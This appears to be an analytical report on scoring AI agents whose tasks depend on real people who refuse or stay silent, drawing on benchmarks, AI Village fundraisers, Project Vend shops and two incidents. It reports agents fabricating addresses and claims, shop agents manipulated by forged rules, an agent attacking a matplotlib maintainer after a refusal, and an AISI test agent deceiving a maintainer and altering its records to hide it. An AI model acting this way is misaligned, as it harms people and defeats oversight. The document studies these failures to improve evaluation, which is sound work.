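An agent can read its list of tools to find out whether it has a payment tool, but it has no similar way to find out whether a silent venue will reply. Chen and colleagues score an agent's decision from the moment decisive evidence becomes available. That moment is clear when a venue refuses, at least for that venue and date, but if the venue stays silent, the evidence may not come until the day of the workshop.

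*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) does include deadlines for a reply. The benchmark simulates a smartphone with messages, email, a calendar and a taxi app, and time keeps passing while the agent thinks. In one task, the agent must message each colleague the user is due to meet that day to ask who is ordering the cab. If nobody answers within three minutes, the agent must order one itself.

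This tests whether an agent can keep track of time, but the user has already decided how long to wait and what to do next. *ARE* (2025), an earlier paper on the same benchmark, says that the timed tasks last at most five minutes and that the agent must act within a set margin of the right time. Scoring is pass or fail, so an agent that sends every message but orders the cab too late gets no credit. GPT-5 had the best overall score, 42%, when set to reason at length, but Froger and colleagues report that it failed on time-sensitive tasks, where long reasoning is a disadvantage.

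*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the decision to the agent. A main agent divides a job among several subagents and keeps working while they do their parts. The benchmark has 200 tasks covering eight kinds of event, such as a late correction or a subagent failure. Half the score is for the result and half is for how the agent responded to the event. The second half can include points for making the necessary changes, keeping valid work, avoiding prohibited actions and checking the outcome.

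In one group of tasks, an important result is late and there is less capacity to run subagents. The main agent can wait, cancel the work, give it to another subagent or carry on with something else. The nine agents tested averaged 60.7 out of 100, their highest average for any kind of event. This average covers all four choices, so it doesn't show whether agents were better at waiting than at cancelling.

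The agents averaged only 12.2 in cases where a subagent failed, including those where it declined the work. In one example, a delivery subagent turns down part of an order, and the main agent should give that part to someone else without disrupting the routes that already work. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 35.8 in these cases, and the worst scored 1.7.

The gap between 60.7 and 12.2 doesn't prove that agents handle delays much better than refusals, because the two groups use different tasks and a run scores zero if the main agent finishes before it receives the result it is supposed to respond to. Zeng and colleagues checked that high scores were possible by testing programs written to give the right response. Across all eight kinds of event, these programs scored at least 96 in tests with three of the agents.

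A subagent also differs from a venue manager because the main agent can replace a subagent or cancel its work without asking. The workshop agent can write to another venue after a refusal, but it can't get someone else to approve the client's quote.

None of these five benchmarks tests an agent with a real person who refuses or doesn't reply, or scores an agent on deciding for itself how long to wait for a simulated person. The closest tests are the declined delivery and the three-minute wait for a cab.

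A tester could build such a benchmark from simulated venues, including some that refuse, some that reply late and some that never reply. The agent would get records of how quickly similar venues had answered. Its score would depend on its average result over many venues, with a penalty for waiting, so a single late reply wouldn't make a sensible decision to stop count as a failure. The tester could then compare the agent against the stopping rule for silent venues.

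### How to score a correct stop

When an agent is right to stop, its score should cover the steps within its control that it completed, how it explained what blocked it, and whether someone else can take over from it. Suppose the careful agent had permission to contact only three venues, and all three said they were full on the 12th. The agent could then end the run in several ways.

| What the agent tells the client | Controlled steps before the stop | Account of the blocker | Handover |
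|---|---|---|---|
| "All three venues are full on the 12th, and we have no room on hold. Their replies are attached. Should I ask about the 19th or look for a fourth venue?" | 2 of 2 | Accurate | Usable |
| "No venue in the city is free on the 12th." | 2 of 2 | Overstated | Misleading |
| Nothing | 2 of 2 | Missing | Missing |
| "Your venue is booked." | 2 of 2 | False | Harmful |

Adding up points would give the last two endings the same score if a missing report and a false one both earned zero. But the false report is likely to do more harm, because a client who believes the room is booked may invite 30 people, while one who hears nothing will probably ask what happened. An agent that falsely claims success should therefore fail the whole stopping test, as it does under Chen and colleagues' rule. Its marks for steps A and B can stay in a separate column, since the shortlist and enquiries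 were good.

The account of the blocker should also distinguish a refusal from silence. If a venue hasn't replied in six days, the agent should say that rather than report that the venue is unavailable, because the client may choose differently. A grader can compare the account with the agent's inbox. It shouldn't require a particular word, because agents may explain the same problem differently.

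One way to test the handover is to give it to a second agent or a person and ask them to continue. If they have to write to the same three venues again, the handover has failed, and the venues have to deal with the same request twice. A good handover would list who the agent contacted, what they said and when, any enquiries or holds still open, anything the client has already paid for or promised, and the decision the client now has to make.

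The agent should get no credit for any of this if it stopped too early, for example when it was still free to contact a fourth venue. The tester should also run a matching task in which one of the three venues does have a room. On that task, an agent that always stops at the first refusal and writes an excellent report would lose the marks for the booking it could have made.

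## Observations of agents working with real people

A few organisations have given agents goals that depend on real donors, guests and customers. Simulated users mostly do what a tester tells them, but these people don't.

In the AI Village, a project run by AI Digest, each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Google account, and the agents share a group chat. The organisers set a goal and let anyone watch. In April 2025 and again in April 2026, the goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as possible.

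### Two fundraisers

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $1,984 | $510 |
| Agents | Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout; o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took over from o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1; Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 joined near the end |
| Running time | About 2 hours a day for 30 days | Similar total hours intended |
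| Could the public join the chat? | Yes | No |
| Messages to strangers | Before the organisers restricted them | Needed the organisers' approval |
| Output | Donation page, Twitter account, press release, online Q&A, forum post | Donation page, several websites, promotional video, quiz |

The 2025 details come from Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, one of the organisers' own posts. A later post, *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026), attributes the drop in donations mainly to a lack of public interest. Most of the 2025 donations came from people who were watching the agents, and fewer people watched in 2026. AI agents had become less of a novelty, and visitors could no longer talk to them in the chat. The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs, having just spent a week on social networks built for agents.

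The agents were only partly responsible for this, since they couldn't control the public's interest or the rules of the chat, but they did choose whom to address. Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on one small blogging platform for agents, where few readers could have had money to give.

Closing the chat also had mixed effects. In 2025, visitors distracted the agents by asking for games and for maths tutoring in Spanish, but one visitor pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trying to thank donors at an email address it had made up.

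The organisers had good reason to restrict messages to strangers. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that on later goals Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most containing false claims, such as partnerships with charities that didn't exist. Only a few dozen reached anyone. Some people also treated the agents' unsolicited thank-you notes as spam. The organisers then told the agents not to write to people who hadn't contacted them. If that rule reduced donations to the 2026 fundraiser, it would be perverse to mark the agents down for obeying it.

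The conditions also seem to have changed during the 2026 run. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) includes a language model's summary, with a warning that it may contain errors. According to the summary, twelve days in, the organisers introduced a tool for requesting approval, and a fault lost that day's requests. They also told the agents that the total to beat was about $2,000, not the $232 they had been using.

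The same summary counts 17 donors, which makes the average gift $30. One more donor giving $1,500 would have put the 2026 team ahead without any change in what the agents did. By the informativeness principle, the money raised is still some evidence about the agents' work, but weak evidence when the audience and the rules changed along with the models.

The organisers could have compared the agents on steps like these:

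| Controlled step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Open a working donation page | Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed it in 2025 while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed; Opus managed it in 2026 |
| Put the appeal where people with money will see it | The 2025 agents had hundreds of Twitter followers; GPT-5.4 had barely 10, and most of the 2026 promotion went to AIs |
| Check that a donor's address exists before writing to it | Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented one |
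| Ask for approval before writing to strangers | Applies only to 2026 |
| Make sure that public claims are true | In 2026, a viewer complained that automatic thank-you notes misleadingly seemed to come from the agents |

This comparison doesn't favour the newer models in every respect. The older team seems to have chosen its audience better, although it hardly had to look for one because the public was already in the chat. The table should exclude posting to Reddit, because Reddit controls who may post and suspended o1 for being a bot. It should also exclude the number of websites and comments, because an agent can produce any number of them without reaching a donor.

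### Two events

In spring 2025, the agents' goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, 23 came. A year later, a group that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 organised another event in San Francisco, and 15 people came. The second figure may be slightly off because it comes from a machine-written summary in AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026). The equivalent summary for the first event, from AI Digest (2025), gives about 25 guests, but the organisers counted 23.

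The numbers are a poor measure of the agents' performance because people did so much of the work. The 2025 agents spent weeks emailing venues. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* reports that by day 20 the organisers had told them to stop looking and pick a park. One agent, o3, then made up a 93-person mailing list, and all four agents spent days trying to recover it.

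In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo describes hosting the evening. She brought a laptop and a satellite internet connection because the park has poor mobile coverage. The agents sent slides, posters and a QR code to her 22 minutes before the start, and the code didn't work. She knew most of the people who came, so the attendance partly measures how many friends she has.

In 2026, the organisers gave the agents a week of Schiavo's time and $1,000 for her to spend on their behalf. According to the summary, she offered them two venues, signed the rental agreement, and did the shopping and printing. The 2025 agents had failed to find a venue, but the 2026 agents got one with little effort.

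More than 70 people had signed up for the second event. In the workshop example, an agent with 70 acceptances would have good reason to expect 30 people to come, and a grader that counted acceptances would give full marks for step F. With the second event's turnout, the room would have been half empty. The agent could have sent reminders or invited more people, and a grader can check whether it did either.

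### A shop with real customers

An agent running a shop deals with other people far more often than one organising a single event. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, who were Anthropic employees. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, stocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. The shop lost money, and AI Central's *AI Runs the Store* reports that its net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800.

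Some of the mistakes were entirely the agent's. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost. The shop's value fell most sharply when the agent bought a large batch of the cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

The agent also lost money when employees, as customers, talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including one of the cubes. Agreeing was still the agent's decision, so a fair grader would separate how often customers asked, which is mostly outside the agent's control, from how often it agreed when asked. A shop full of mischievous employees will lose more than an ordinary one even if the agent agrees to the same share of requests in both.

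The second phase went much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared, even as the business expanded to New York and London. But Anthropic had changed many things:

- The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later on Sonnet 4.5.
- It could see what it had paid for each item, search suppliers' websites more thoroughly and collect payment before ordering.
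- Its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before making a quote.
- A second agent, nicknamed Seymour Cash, acted as its manager.
- Employees had begun to tire of pressing it for deals.

Anthropic considers the required checks among the most useful changes but doubts that the manager helped. After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager also approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. Some of the fall in discounts would have happened anyway if fewer employees were asking for them. The shop's accounts can't show how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

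They also leave out mistakes that somebody caught. Both agents were ready to agree to a contract on the future price of onions until an employee told them that US law forbids such contracts. Claudius, which had no authority to hire anyone, began negotiating to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Neither mistake cost the shop anything, because people stepped in.

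### The same shop in a newsroom

In November 2025, Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try both versions with the same staff. Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima, describes how nearly 70 journalists tried to break the first version. After more than 140 messages, one got it to behave like a Soviet vending machine and hold a giveaway. When another cited an invented company rule, it set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

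The second version, with a newer model and the manager, replaced the first after a week. It refused discounts for a while. Then a reporter produced forged board minutes suspending for-profit sales. Both agents accepted the minutes and made everything free again.

This comparison is fairer than the one between the two office phases because the customers were the same people. But they had practised for a week on the first version, so the second faced a harder test and may have been better even though it failed. The trial also couldn't separate the effects of the new model and the new manager, because both were introduced at the same time.

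### Later shops

Andon Labs has since made larger claims. In June 2026, its co-founder Lukas Petersson said he didn't think humans could do much better at running the office machine (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He gave no profit figures and described no test with a human operator.

*Fortune* magazine, which published the interview, had tried a similar agent on about 25 of its staff. The agent rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, but when dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the staff needed it. The goods arrived just in time, so, as with the careless workshop run, the outcome alone didn't show how poorly the agent had worked.

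The company's most ambitious trial is a San Francisco shop managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna had $100,000 to spend and two employees to manage, in premises that cost $7,500 a month. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a visiting SFGate reporter who said the balance was down to $60,000 by September. Some of the money may have gone on stock, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean a loss. If the rent also came out of the balance, five months would account for $37,500 of the $40,000, and the founders, not Luna, signed the lease.

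The shop's human clerks also affect the result, because an employee who quietly disregards bad instructions makes the agent's management look better than it is. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store while an AI kept a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. Luna also kept asking him to remove a loose coaster that was actually an electrical cover.

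### Making the results comparable

Tekofsky calls the Village's results existence proofs rather than controlled measurements. One run is enough to show that an agent can accept forged board minutes, or can flood a small website with comments when hardly anyone is paying attention. Field runs also show how agents respond to help. For example, GPT-5.4 had assumed it couldn't open a YouTube channel, but opened one after a viewer told it that it could.

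Simulated users might never have produced these situations, and a developer can turn each into a test. The anecdotes don't show how often such things happen, because people remember and report the striking ones. The organisers searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases where an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. That count excludes the many falsehoods they found where the agent hadn't expressed such an intention.

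The most obvious way to compare models is to run them at the same time. The Village held a contest in 2025 in which each agent ran its own online merchandise shop. Claude Opus 4 made $126 in profit, and its rivals made about $40. A change in public interest can't easily explain the gap, since all the shops traded during the same weeks. But each model ran only once, the shops may have competed for the same customers, and a handful of extra sales could account for the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept misclicking, and it blamed faults in the website. A fresh copy might not have come to expect the website to be faulty.

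A stricter version would send each visitor at random to one of two agents, but this would take many visitors. If 2% of visitors give money to one agent's appeal and 3% to the other's, each agent needs about 3,800 visitors for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Random assignment also prevents the agents from choosing their audience, and their choice of audience was probably the 2026 team's worst mistake. Testing how well agents make that choice would require several complete campaigns for each model, run side by side with separate groups of potential donors.

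Comparing the agents with a human operator would help show how hard the task was. If an experienced fundraiser raised $500 under the 2026 rules, the agents' $510 would look respectable. Petersson suggests that companies let an AI run a shadow copy of the business alongside the real one. If the copy only records what the AI would have done, it can test steps the AI controls, such as setting a price, but not whether customers would have paid that price. A real trial needs two shops with the same budget, tools and physical help. Even then, customers may treat the AI and human operators differently. People gave to the Village partly because AIs were asking, and a reporter sent an AI shopkeeper 140 messages to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine, which few reporters would do to a human.

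Another fix is to divide the result by audience size, which is better measured by the number of people who saw the appeal and could have given than by Twitter followers. The 2026 team raised about $51 per follower, while the 2025 team, with at least 200 followers, raised less than $10 per follower, so adjusting for followers would reverse the ranking. That reversal would be absurd, because most of the 2025 money came from people watching the Village. Counting posts or page views would be no better when most of the readers are agents.

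Adjusting for the whole audience would penalise an agent for finding new people, because strangers usually give less than existing fans. Discarding every run in which a client made a mistake creates a similar bias, because it also removes something the agent helped to create. It is safer to adjust only for the audience that existed before the run began. If one workshop client supplies a mailing list of 400 people and another a list of 60, a fair comparison of attendance should allow for that difference, but not for the guests that either agent found itself.

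## Reported cases of agents that met a refusal

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent. Within hours, the agent published an attack on him by name. Shambaugh described the incident in four blog posts, under the title *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The case is useful for studying partial credit because the stages are easy to separate. The agent could write and submit the code, but only the maintainers could accept it.

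### The change and the attack

The agent went by MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, then new software for running agents with little supervision. It kept a blog about its work. In *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), it describes replacing a function in matplotlib with faster equivalents. It first replaced all 52 uses, across 20 files, and the project's automatic tests failed because the faster functions handle some inputs differently. It then cut the change to nine replacements in four files, and the tests passed. (A post dated the next day mentions only three places in three files, so either the agent trimmed the change again or one of the posts is wrong.) According to the first post, the agent's next step was to wait for the maintainers' review.

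Shambaugh closed the request, explaining that the agent's own website identified it as an AI and that the issue was "intended for human contributors", as Mossdorf reports in *WTF*. Matplotlib required that a person who understands the change be involved in any new code. In his first post, copied on Longterm Wiki's page *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh attributes this policy to a surge of poor contributions written with AI. The maintainers had also set this issue aside for beginners. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself and spent longer writing it up than coding it would have taken, so that a newcomer could learn from it.

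In its log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent listed the closure under "Obstacle encountered" and its response under "Counterattack". It searched Shambaugh's past contributions and found that the project had accepted a 25% speed-up from him, while the agent claimed 36% for its own change. It then published a post accusing him of hypocrisy and linked to it from the closed request. Shambaugh says the post also speculated about his insecurities, presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the web. The next steps the agent listed in the log included watching for his reply and perhaps appealing to the other maintainers.

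The agent apologized about a day later. In Longterm Wiki's copy of *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, the agent admits that its response was personal and unfair, and that it should have asked for clarification. But the attack stayed online, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

### Who decided to attack

The agent's operator came forward anonymously later that month and called the project a social experiment. The operator claims to have told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and open requests, and to have supervised it mostly through replies of five to ten words. When the agent mentioned a comment on one of its requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. The operator also claims to have responded to the agent's report of the angry reaction only by telling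 it to act more professionally.

| Part of the story | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The request, its closure, the attack and the apology | Public posts and GitHub records |
| The brief supervision and the lack of any order to attack | The anonymous operator's word |
| The agent's instruction file | The operator's copy, and a matching but incomplete copy on the agent's blog |
| That the agent acted without direction | Shambaugh's estimate, 75% |

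Shambaugh gives a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. By his estimates, an agent very probably wrote the attack, but it is a good deal less certain that the agent itself chose to write it.

The evidence bears mostly on the first point. According to Shambaugh's third post, the account was active day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours in. A person could hardly have kept that up. But an operator could have sent a one-line order at any time without leaving a trace on GitHub, so the activity would look much the same with or without an order. Shambaugh's better evidence against an order is that the agent attacked nobody else, though a troll's agent might have, and that its instructions alone could explain the attack. Willison (2026), in a post also called *An AI Agent Published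 a Hit Piece on Me*, thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but noted that someone could easily prompt it to.

A later comment by the agent doesn't settle the matter. The agent said it received guidance only after the attack, which fits the operator's account. But the guidance it described, which included not wasting tokens on arguing, differed from what the operator described, and the agent seemed to say that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh thinks the comment is too confused to be strong evidence.

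### Instructions with no way to stop

OpenClaw keeps an agent's character in a plain text file. This agent's file describes it as a "scientific programming God" and includes an instruction to have strong opinions and another, "Don't stand down", for when it is right. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file is. It contains no instructions to be malicious and none of the tricks people use to get round a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file, and the operator claims not to know when the line about standing down appeared.

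The file contains no instructions for handling a refusal. The agent is told to try to work things out alone and then ask for help if it is stuck, but an operator who answers "dont ask me" has more or less withdrawn that offer. The agent had a goal and encouragement to persist, but no obvious way to report that the request had failed.

The operator described the job as finding bugs, fixing them and opening requests, none of which requires a maintainer's approval. By that description, the agent had finished its work on this issue once it opened the request. An agent told explicitly that "submitted, then refused" was an acceptable result would have had less reason to treat the closure as an obstacle.

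The file's one firm rule was, in cruder words, to behave decently and keep private things private. That rule left the agent to judge its own conduct, and in its log the agent described the attack as a stand against discrimination. A limit on its actions would have been more reliable. If the agent's software had held any post about a named person until the operator approved it, the attack would have stayed a draft, unless this was one of the 20% of cases where the operator wanted it published.

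### Where it should have stopped

| Stage | Who settled it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the project would take this change from an agent | Agent | Apparently skipped |
| Write a change that passes the tests | Agent | Done at the second attempt |
| Submit it for review | Agent | Done |
| Accept the change | Maintainers | Refused |
| Respond to the refusal | Agent | Attacked the maintainer, later apologised |

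The best time for the agent to stop was before it wrote any code, because there was already evidence that an agent working alone couldn't complete the task. In its apology, the agent promised to read projects' policies before contributing, which suggests that it hadn't done so here.

After Shambaugh closed the pull request, the agent had no good reason to keep pursuing it. The refusal was clear, and better code wouldn't have changed the stated reason for it. The agent could still have asked a polite question about the policy, told its operator what had happened and looked for a project that accepts work from agents. It could also have offered to help a person who understood the code with a different matplotlib issue, which would have been a new request. Appealing to the other maintainers would have been closer to repeating the old one, because the rule was the project's and not just Shambaugh's.

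The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth having, so they wouldn't have merged the code from anyone. Marking the agent down for this would be unfair, since the issue had asked for the change and Shambaugh himself had proposed it. But the decision undercuts the attack, which assumed that only prejudice kept a good change out of the library.

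### Three ways to score the run

Suppose each of the agent's four stages is worth one point, and a third rule subtracts a full point for harming someone. The table compares the actual run with two hypothetical ones.

| Scoring rule | Attacked, still refused (the actual run) | Stopped and told the operator | Attacked, and the maintainer gave in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of controlled steps | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
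| Share of controlled steps, less 1 for harm | −0.50 | 0.75 | −0.50 |

A score based only on acceptance is the same for the attack as for a graceful exit. This kind of scoring is most dangerous just after a refusal, because the agent's score is already zero and can't fall any further.

Scoring the steps the agent controls ranks the runs correctly if the response to the refusal counts as a step. A grader that stopped at the submission would give all three runs two out of three. Even with the response counted, an agent that attacks loses only a quarter of the marks, the same as one that stops but forgets to tell its operator. The attack is much worse, which is a reason to penalize it separately.

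The penalty has to be large enough to deter attacks even when graders miss some of them. Suppose an agent earns one point for acceptance and nothing otherwise, and an attack has a 10% chance of changing the maintainer's mind. If the grader catches every attack, any penalty above 0.1 points makes attacking lower the agent's expected score. If it catches one in five, the penalty has to exceed 0.5 points.

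A grader can score progress from the final state, but it should record the worst harm that occurred at any point. If this agent had deleted its post after a day, final-state scoring would have found no harm, although people had already read it. Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. The grader could still reduce the penalty for a prompt correction, so that an agent that has done harm has an incentive to repair it. This agent's apology would reduce the penalty only slightly, if at all, because the attack was still online.

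### A refusal during a safety test

A more serious case occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, it was running agents on cybersecurity challenges inside simulated networks, with access to the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst sequence, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a real open-source project and used deception to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

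Matplotlib's maintainers had invited contributions from the public, but AISI's challenge was not meant to depend on anyone else. The agent added a step that depended on a maintainer, who did not know about the test. A grader that checked only whether the agent solved the challenge would have given full marks if the deception had worked, and would have recorded the maintainer's refusal as an ordinary failure.

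When someone questioned the code in public, the agent altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A grader reading only what remained online could have missed the attempt, so the evidence of harm has to come from a log that the agent can't edit. AISI discovered the problem because its security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, but it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

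An error in the prompt was part of the cause. In several runs, it led the agent to treat the challenge as impossible to solve within the rules, and AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. The agent should have reported that no permitted solution seemed to exist. But the error can't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent acted this way even when it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

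The agents also had no explicit instruction against deceiving people. AISI says it hadn't previously been clear that models with alignment training needed one. But it is mainly responding by restricting internet access, adding monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checking that each task can be solved by the intended route.

AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, leaves open how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. This matters for blame in Chockler and Halpern's sense, which depends on what the agent believed, but the maintainer had to deal with the code either way.

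### How often, and why

Like the runs in the AI Village, these cases show what agents can do but not how often agents in general do it.

Nobody can estimate from the matplotlib case how often agents attack someone after a refusal, because nobody knows how many agents have had code refused and moved on. The same agent submitted changes to other projects and, as far as Shambaugh knows, attacked nobody else, but he doesn't say in his posts how many of those changes maintainers turned down.

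AISI reports 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the ten affected runs involved Mythos, or 21% of its runs, and one involved Sol. The 21% figure is hard to generalise beyond this test. The developers' filters against cyber misuse were off, and some prompts were wrong. The runs also weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts and materials that an earlier one had left behind. AISI declines to say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

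The cases also can't show that a scoring rule caused the behaviour. An agent rewarded in training when other people agree would have a reason to pressure them, but there is no evidence that anyone trained Rathbun that way. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator rotated between models from several companies, so it isn't clear which model wrote the attack. Rathbun's instruction file could also explain the attack. AISI attributes its agents' actions to persistence on a hard task. That explanation concerns the goal in the prompt and leaves open how training contributed.

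An experiment could separate these causes without exposing a real maintainer to another attack. A tester could have a simulated maintainer refuse the same change hundreds of times, with "Don't stand down" in the instructions for half the runs. To test the scoring rule, the tester would train two copies of a model, rewarding one for acceptance and the other for the steps it controls, and give both the same refusals. Rare behaviour takes many trials to measure. If 300 independent refusals produced no attacks, the true attack rate would probably be below 1%. The tester would need about 770 refusals per copy for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% rate from a 3% rate at the 5% significance level.
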